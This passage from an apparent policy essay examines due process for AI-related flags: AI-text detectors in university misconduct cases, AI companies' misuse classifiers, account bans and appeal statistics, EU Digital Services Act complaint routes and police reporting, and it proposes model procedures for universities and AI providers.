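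China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require platforms to check uploaded files and label them according to the evidence. If a file's metadata shows that it was AI-generated, the platform must say so. If only the uploader declares it, the platform says that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected. These graded labels are more honest than a single label because they show viewers how sure the platform is. The measures set out no procedure for creators who dispute a label. Earlier Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media do require an appeal channel with published time limits, so a creator would have to try the channels set up under those rules.

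### Why "used AI" is often the wrong question

Turnitin estimates that more than half of Australian university assignments now involve some AI, as Shukur (2026) reports in *More than half of Australian university students use AI*. Much of that use is permitted, so evidence that a student used AI is often not evidence of misconduct. Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, objects to treating AI use as either permitted or cheating, and argues that AI use is a question of learning for people writing in a second language.

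Detectors are poor at distinguishing text a chatbot wrote from text it only rewrote. When Karr and colleagues had a chatbot write new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged about 97% of them, at most about one and a half times the share it flagged when the chatbot had only rewritten the authors' own text. GPTZero did slightly better, flagging new abstracts at about twice the rate of rewritten ones. Suppose a course allows students to polish their drafts with a chatbot, and ten do so for every one who has it write the essay. At Pangram's rates for the older abstracts, 64% for rewritten text and 97% for new text, only about 13% of the flags in those two groups would be for students who broke the rule.

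Karr and colleagues tested published abstracts, so the figures for student essays may differ. But a university still can't tell from a flag which of the two things a student did.

A narrower label names the act and the rule:

| Broad label | Narrower label |
|---|---|
| This essay is AI-written | A chatbot drafted sections 2 and 3, and the brief allowed AI only for spelling |
| This photo was made with AI | The photographer used a generative tool to remove a lamp post |
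| This review is AI-generated | The reviewer gave a confidential paper to a chatbot |

The accused can tell from each narrow label what they need to answer. Ansari's paper includes a similarly specific disclosure, which no detector could reconstruct from the finished text. According to the paper, a language model extracted data and proposed codes for each source, AI tools drafted early versions of the research questions, and the author reviewed all of this output.

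Ansari notes limited evidence that many students don't complete the AI-use declarations their universities require. Fear of punishment may be one reason. *What UK university AI policies actually do* (Illingworth, 2026), a study of 96 institutions, concludes that most policies use the language of education but work as compliance instruments. Ansari would start with what an assignment is supposed to show. If a degree has to certify that students can write unaided, the university should test that under supervision. If it wants to see the best analysis students can produce with ordinary tools, it can allow AI and mark the analysis. Thirty-one of the 55 documents already define named categories of AI use, which gives a panel something more precise to prove.

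### A model procedure for a university

1. Each assignment brief states which AI help it allows, and which drafts or file histories students must keep.

2. The marker writes down any concerns before seeing a detector's score.

3. An integrity officer who doesn't teach the student decides whether to open a case. The officer needs some evidence besides the score and acts within 15 working days of submission.

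4. The officer writes to the student, stating what the university thinks they did and which rule forbids it. The letter includes all the evidence, with the full detector report, and explains how to find an adviser. The student has ten working days to reply, and no penalty applies until the case ends.

5. Within two weeks of the reply, two members of staff discuss the work with the student, who may bring an adviser. They ask how the student wrote it as well as what it means, and adjust the meeting for disability or language. They record it and let the student correct the record.

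6. The university asks only for material about this assignment. Missing drafts count against the student only if the brief required them.

7. Three people who took no part in the investigation decide the case. The university must prove it, on the balance of probabilities for a resubmission or a capped mark, and to about 90% for suspension or expulsion. The panel looks at the detector score last, alongside the detector's error rates for similar writers and tasks.

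8. Within ten working days, the panel sends written reasons. They cover the student's main points and explain why a lesser penalty wouldn't do.

9. The student has 20 working days to appeal to different people, who can reconsider the facts and must answer within another 20. Their letter explains how to complain to an outside body.

10. If the student wins at any stage, the university restores the mark, clears the record and corrects anyone it told. Each year it publishes how many flags it received, how many cases it opened and how many ended with the student cleared.

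## Misuse flags and account bans worked through

An AI company that suspects misuse has more choices than a university does. It can refuse one request, answer it with a weaker model, send a warning, suspend the account, close it or call the police.

### Blocks, extra checks and weaker models

Software does most of the detecting. Anthropic uses versions of its Claude models as classifiers, each checking ongoing conversations for one kind of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. OpenAI uses similar tools, along with reports from users.

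The mildest response to a misuse flag is an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes this for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of its most capable public models. Classifiers check every request, and if one flags a hacking technique or a question about virology, a model from the weaker Opus line usually answers instead. The user sees a notice and can edit the message or switch back. Anthropic calls these blocks intentionally broad and advises against using the two models for professional biology research. A low threshold makes sense here because a wrong flag usually leaves the user with only a somewhat weaker answer.

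A wrong block can still cost the user money. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so users can set one off with text they never typed, as the cybersecurity recruiter believed the résumés had done. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before giving any answer, in the categories where it says false positives are rarest. Users can report a wrong block through a feedback button, but Anthropic doesn't mention refunding the charge. Refunding confirmed mistakes would cost little if they are as rare as it says.

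OpenAI may slow a request down instead. For some of its GPT-5.6 models, software runs an extra safety check on requests about hacking or biology, and the user can retry with a faster, weaker model. After many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily apply to everything the account sends. OpenAI tells users that seeing such a notice doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule. Every company that acts on a score alone should tell users the same. But new suspicious activity extends the checks, so someone who teaches network security could stay under them for months without doing anything wrong.

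A misuse flag on a business that builds on OpenAI's models can affect many people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. A business that wants access back before the seven-day period ends must contact support. If the business has given OpenAI a separate code for each user, OpenAI can cut off one person, after human review and warnings. Without the codes, it may cut off the whole organisation. One suspicious user of a tutoring service with 10,000 users could then shut out the other 9,999, so businesses have a strong reason to supply the codes.

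People whose work keeps triggering blocks can ask for verification. Anthropic aims to decide applications for defensive security work within two days and for authorised attack testing within two weeks, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Since July 2026, its privacy policy has also let it ask ordinary users to confirm their age or identity, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. An identity check can show that a stranger hasn't taken over an account, but not that the user owns the television they are taking apart. It also requires users to give up some privacy. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting facial geometry without proper consent.

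### From a warning to a ban

OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it usually warns the user or blocks the answer, and bans accounts only for "egregious behavior". Its current help page describes warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. Each emailed notice should contain an appeal link, and people who can't open the email can use a form to appeal a warning or closure. OpenAI asks for details of the account's activity, the reasons for thinking the decision was wrong and the dates of any suspected break-in. It sets no deadline for replying to appeals.

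OpenAI's pages differ on two points that matter to a banned customer. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts by looking at the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, while *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that staff "may" review flagged content. The help page tells customers to look for the reason in the notice, but the moderation page says that OpenAI "may" send reasons. The community safety page also says that staff review appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is unfortunate wording because an appeal should be able to change the outcome.

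Anthropic may ban people for repeatedly violating its usage policy, creating an account from a country it doesn't serve or breaking its terms of service. A banned person can still log in to reach the appeal form, delete the account and export their data without asking anyone, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. This is a good rule because a wrongly banned customer can recover their work before anyone reads the appeal, but a hijacker may have changed the password they need to log in. People can email to contest a warning, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than usual and sets no deadline for them. Neither company promises on its help page that someone new will review the appeal.

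### What Anthropic's figures can show

Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months. The late 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025), and the early 2025 figures come from its August update, Anthropic (2025). The two latest sets come from Anthropic (2026), published in January, and Anthropic (2026), published in July.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
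|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's reversal figures for early 2026 don't show how many of its 11.4 million bans were wrong, because the people and programs behind about 11 million of them never appealed. Anthropic reversed 0.37% of the bans, but concluding that it got 99.6% right assumes that every unappealed ban was correct. Applying the 10.6% overturn rate for appeals to all the bans gives 1.2 million wrong ones, but this assumes that unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones.

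Let G be the number of successful appeals. As in the sums on fixed payments, a is the share of wrongly banned people who appeal and r the share of those appeals that the company grants. If every successful appeal corrected a real mistake, the number of wrong bans is G / (a × r). For G = 42,000:

| Wrongly banned people who appeal | Valid appeals granted | Wrong bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
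| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 100% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 262,500 | 2.3% |
| 3.5%, the average for all bans | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 2.4 million | 21% |

The last two rows are probably too high. Someone who opens thousands of fake accounts won't appeal each ban, so an honest customer should be more likely than average to appeal. The first row is certainly too low, since not everyone who is wrongly banned appeals. Almost any value between those extremes is consistent with the figures.

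The change from late 2025 is also hard to interpret. Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose 25-fold. The classifiers may have become less accurate, the reviewers may have become better or more generous, or Anthropic may have started banning different kinds of accounts. The definition of a ban may also have changed. The 2025 publications describe bans for violating the usage policy, while the 2026 ones also include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions.

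Many of the 11.4 million bans probably concern fake accounts, payment fraud or people in unsupported countries, so the total isn't a count of dangerous users. Anthropic doesn't break it down. In the same half-year, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for child abuse material, or about one for every 750 bans. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of hacking, surveillance and work on weapons, which it presents as the most notable cases, not typical ones.

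A random audit would settle most of this. If investigators examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 50 wrong, the true share would probably be between 3.7% and 6.5%, or roughly 420,000 to 740,000 wrong bans. At 40 minutes per case, the audit would take 667 hours, less than half a year's work for one reviewer.

Drawing a separate sample for each ban reason would be better. Suppose 10 million of the bans were for region or fake accounts and 1% of those were wrong, while 1.4 million were for what people typed and 20% of those were wrong. That makes 380,000 wrong bans, or 3.3% overall. The average would hide the fact that one in five people banned as dangerous for what they typed had done nothing forbidden.

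Reviewing 398,000 appeals would alone require 148 reviewers, assuming 20 minutes per appeal and 900 hours per reviewer. On the same assumptions, the 52,000 appeals of the previous half-year required 20. If a company kept its staff at 20, each appeal would get 2.7 minutes. Sorting appeals by type reduces the number of reviewers needed. If 300,000 of the appeals depended on a document that takes five minutes to check and the other 98,000 took 40 minutes each, about 100 reviewers could do the work.

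### Mistakes at OpenAI, Google and Meta

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI told customers on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which tracks that page, records that the incident lasted two hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI restored all the accounts without waiting for appeals and emailed the people affected. A similar fault at Discord lasted about two months.

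Some customers say the fix didn't restore their accounts. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that the company was still rejecting appeals after the fault became known. A staff member confirmed the fault and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a staff member suggested that OpenAI might have processed one customer's appeal before rolling out the wider fix. A reviewer who doesn't know about a fault will probably uphold the bans it caused, so the company should reopen every appeal it rejected during the affected period.

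Users also allege a second wave of mistaken bans. One subscriber of more than three years wrote in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* that OpenAI suspended their account on 25 June and answered every appeal with an automated message. The recruiter tanwe alleged a wave of mistaken "cyber abuse" bans and offered to show OpenAI the job postings and prompts. These are accusations from people with a grievance, and OpenAI has not confirmed a second wave. It is also impossible to tell from the forum how many people OpenAI rightly banned for hacking, because few of them would describe what they did. But OpenAI admitted its mistake over the television researcher, and the recruiter's claim would be easy to test, since OpenAI should have the prompts.

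*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a developer called Noah lost his Google account on 28 November 2026 while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. His post about the ban reached millions of people, a Google DeepMind employee promised to help, and he had the account back within a day. Google called the ban "a mistake on our part" and blamed software that looks for hijacked accounts. It said the ban had nothing to do with AI use.

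Many developers had assumed otherwise and said they would keep Google's AI tools away from their main accounts. Google replied that when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. This is the right rule, because a wrong flag in a coding tool shouldn't make someone lose their email. Another developer, Ed Andersen, said a freeze on his payment account had spread to his advertising income and YouTube earnings. If he is right, Google still lets some penalties spread from one service to another. Google also promised wider use of text-message verification, which should help people whose posts don't go viral.

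Meta also uses software to handle appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarizes a New York Times investigation into the closures. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her accounts for fraud in March. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal through an automated process and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney lost a Juneteenth group's accounts after hackers seized them and Meta flagged them for child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and complained to a regulator, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper stepped in. In October, TechRadar's *'It feels almost sick to me'* described another woman who had lost 20 years of photos and contacts and could reach only chatbots.

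Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. Its figures may well be right, and they are a good reason to let software make the first decision. They don't show that the same software should decide appeals, because it would probably repeat most of its own mistakes. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review.

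### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users three ways to challenge a platform's decision, and which ones apply depends on the kind of service.

Article 17 covers hosting services, which store material for their users. If they remove a user's material or close an account because of that material, they must normally give clear and specific reasons. These include the facts and the rule they relied on, whether software was involved, and how to challenge the decision.

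Article 20 applies to online platforms, the hosting services that also spread users' material to the public. They must run a free complaint system that stays open for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, so software alone can't decide a complaint. If Meta's only answer to Hanson was the automated rejection, it's hard to see how that met the rule.

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* states that people can use the routes in both articles against restrictions on their accounts as well as their posts.

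Chatbots don't fit these categories well. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI must assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data from January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But the three routes above apply to hosting services and platforms, so the designation doesn't itself give a banned customer a right to complain.

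The law is unsettled on whether a private chat counts as hosting, and Anthropic treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered by the Act. Publishing a custom chatbot in a public store looks much more like using a platform. Someone banned over private conversations may have a better chance under Article 22 of the GDPR, if software alone made the decision.

The independent bodies offer social media users outside review. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, calls Article 21 revolutionary, though he runs one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe. The centre covers six social media services and no chatbots. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its scope. It took an average of 65 days to decide one.

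| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The body overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases it could examine. Including default decisions would raise the figure to 88%, but a default decision means only that the platform didn't supply the evidence. Selection is a problem here too, since people who go to an outside body probably have better cases than average.

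The process worked worst for account closures. People submitted more than 14,000 disputes and over 5,000 were within scope, but the body examined fewer than 150. It overturned the closure in 35% of those. Platforms often said they couldn't find the offending post, or sent something useless such as the user's profile text. The 35% may therefore be unrepresentative, because the platforms in effect chose which cases the body could see. A platform can reasonably hesitate to give strangers a private message history, but it could send only the messages it relied on.

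*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five of the dispute settlement bodies. Two of its five authors work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of completed cases, and in 72.1% of those where it examined the legal substance. Platforms pay for the procedure and users choose the body, which gives each body some reason to favour users.

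The rulings aren't binding, although platforms must engage in good faith. User Rights found that TikTok handled the material as recommended in nearly 90% of cases and Meta in about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child abuse material, and either exclusion would rule out a European in Rodney's position.

### The case for fast bans without reasons

Security staff have good reasons to act first and explain little. Someone using a chatbot to break into a hospital's network could finish the attack while a warning email sat unread. Detailed reasons can also help an organised abuser change tactics, as the discussion of notice showed. With 11.4 million bans in half a year, even two minutes of human checking before each one would take 380,000 hours, or the work of 422 reviewers.

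The most serious example is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada, on 10 February 2026. Police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over what the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC describes as scenarios involving gun violence, and staff reviewed and banned the account.

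In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning that would have led them to contact the police. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, despite its system for detecting people who return after a ban. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by a law firm critical of the company, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to alert the police.

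Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for acting on serious flags and looking for a banned person's other accounts, but a weak one for hiding the reasons. OpenAI banned her account, and that didn't stop her from using ChatGPT or from planning an attack without it. A report to the police might have mattered, and a company can make one whether or not it gives the customer an explanation.

A company can suspend an account within seconds and still explain why the same day. If the explanation would alert someone the police are investigating, the company can delay it for a fixed period. A broad policy of not explaining suspensions mostly affects people the police aren't investigating.

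### Reports to the authorities

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess hard cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

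Looser criteria produce more false reports, because few people who talk about violence commit it. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 accounts that software flagged for violent talk, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers report nine of those ten and only 1% of the others, the police receive about 1,009 reports, and about 1,000 of them (99%) concern people who would not have attacked anyone.

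That can still be the right policy. If a careful police check does one unit of harm to an innocent person and a missed attacker does 1,000, the formula for the standard of proof gives a reporting threshold of about a 0.1% chance that the person will attack. The people in these reports average 0.9%. But the same evidence is far too weak for an arrest or a search with guns drawn, so a report should state how uncertain it is. Otherwise an officer may treat "flagged by OpenAI" as proof, much as Orion Newby's professor treated Turnitin's 100% score.

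Child abuse reports raise a milder version of the same problem. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching uploads with known images and 2,018 from a classifier for uncatalogued images. A match is strong evidence, although Discord's software wrongly matched chessboards and spreadsheets. The classifier only estimates whether a new image shows abuse. A trained person should look at the image before the company reports anyone to the authorities.

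People may never learn that a company reported them. Anthropic says it tells users when a government asks for their data, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency, but that promise does not cover reports the company makes on its own initiative. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the policy lets Anthropic disclose data on a "good-faith belief", a weaker standard than the warrant or subpoena that Anthropic says it requires for government requests except in emergencies. The critic expects Anthropic to follow the weaker standard under pressure and warns that a false positive sent to the police is more than a minor inconvenience.

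### A model procedure in five tiers

The tiers are ordered from the mildest response to the most severe. Payment fraud and false account details are in tier 3, and using a chatbot to defraud other people is in tier 4.

| Tier | Response | What software may do alone | When a person must check | Appeal answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doubtful request | Refuse it, or answer with a weaker model | Everything | Weekly random sample | 5 days, if blocks keep recurring |
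| 2. Repeated doubtful requests | Warn, or block that subject only | Restrict for up to 7 days | Before extending the restriction | 3 days |
| 3. Region, payment or identity problem | Suspend the account | Suspend | Before refusing any appeal | 5 days |
| 4. Serious misuse | Close the account | Apply the tier 2 restriction | Before closure, within 3 days of the flag | 10 days |
| 5. Danger to life | Suspend all linked accounts and consider a report to the police | Suspend | Within 4 hours | 3 days |

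These rules apply as well:

1. The company sends a notice the same day, with the rule, the conversations it relied on, the effect and the way to appeal. In tier 5 the police can ask in writing for a delay of 30 days, and must ask again to extend it.

2. People have 30 days from the notice to appeal, and the company keeps the evidence until every appeal has ended. Someone who can't log in can appeal by email after an identity check.

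3. In tiers 4 and 5, the first reviewer doesn't hear the appeal. If the company misses a deadline, it restores access the next day unless a named manager certifies in writing that this would be dangerous.

4. A flag in one service affects only that service, unless the evidence shows that someone has hijacked the whole account.

5. A banned person can export their own files at once, apart from illegal material, and gets unused credit back within 14 days unless the payment was fraudulent.

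6. If the company discovers a fault, it reopens every ban and every rejected appeal from the affected period within seven days, without waiting for anyone to complain.

7. Two trained people approve each report to the police, except when waiting for the second would put a life at risk. The report separates what the person wrote from what the company infers. If the company later reverses the label, it corrects the report within 24 hours.

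8. Anyone who loses an appeal in tiers 3 to 5 can go to an independent body, which receives the conversations within ten days. The company carries out the ruling within 14 days or publishes its reasons for refusing.

9. Every half-year the company publishes its bans, appeals and reversals by reason, together with a random audit of 1,000 bans for each reason.
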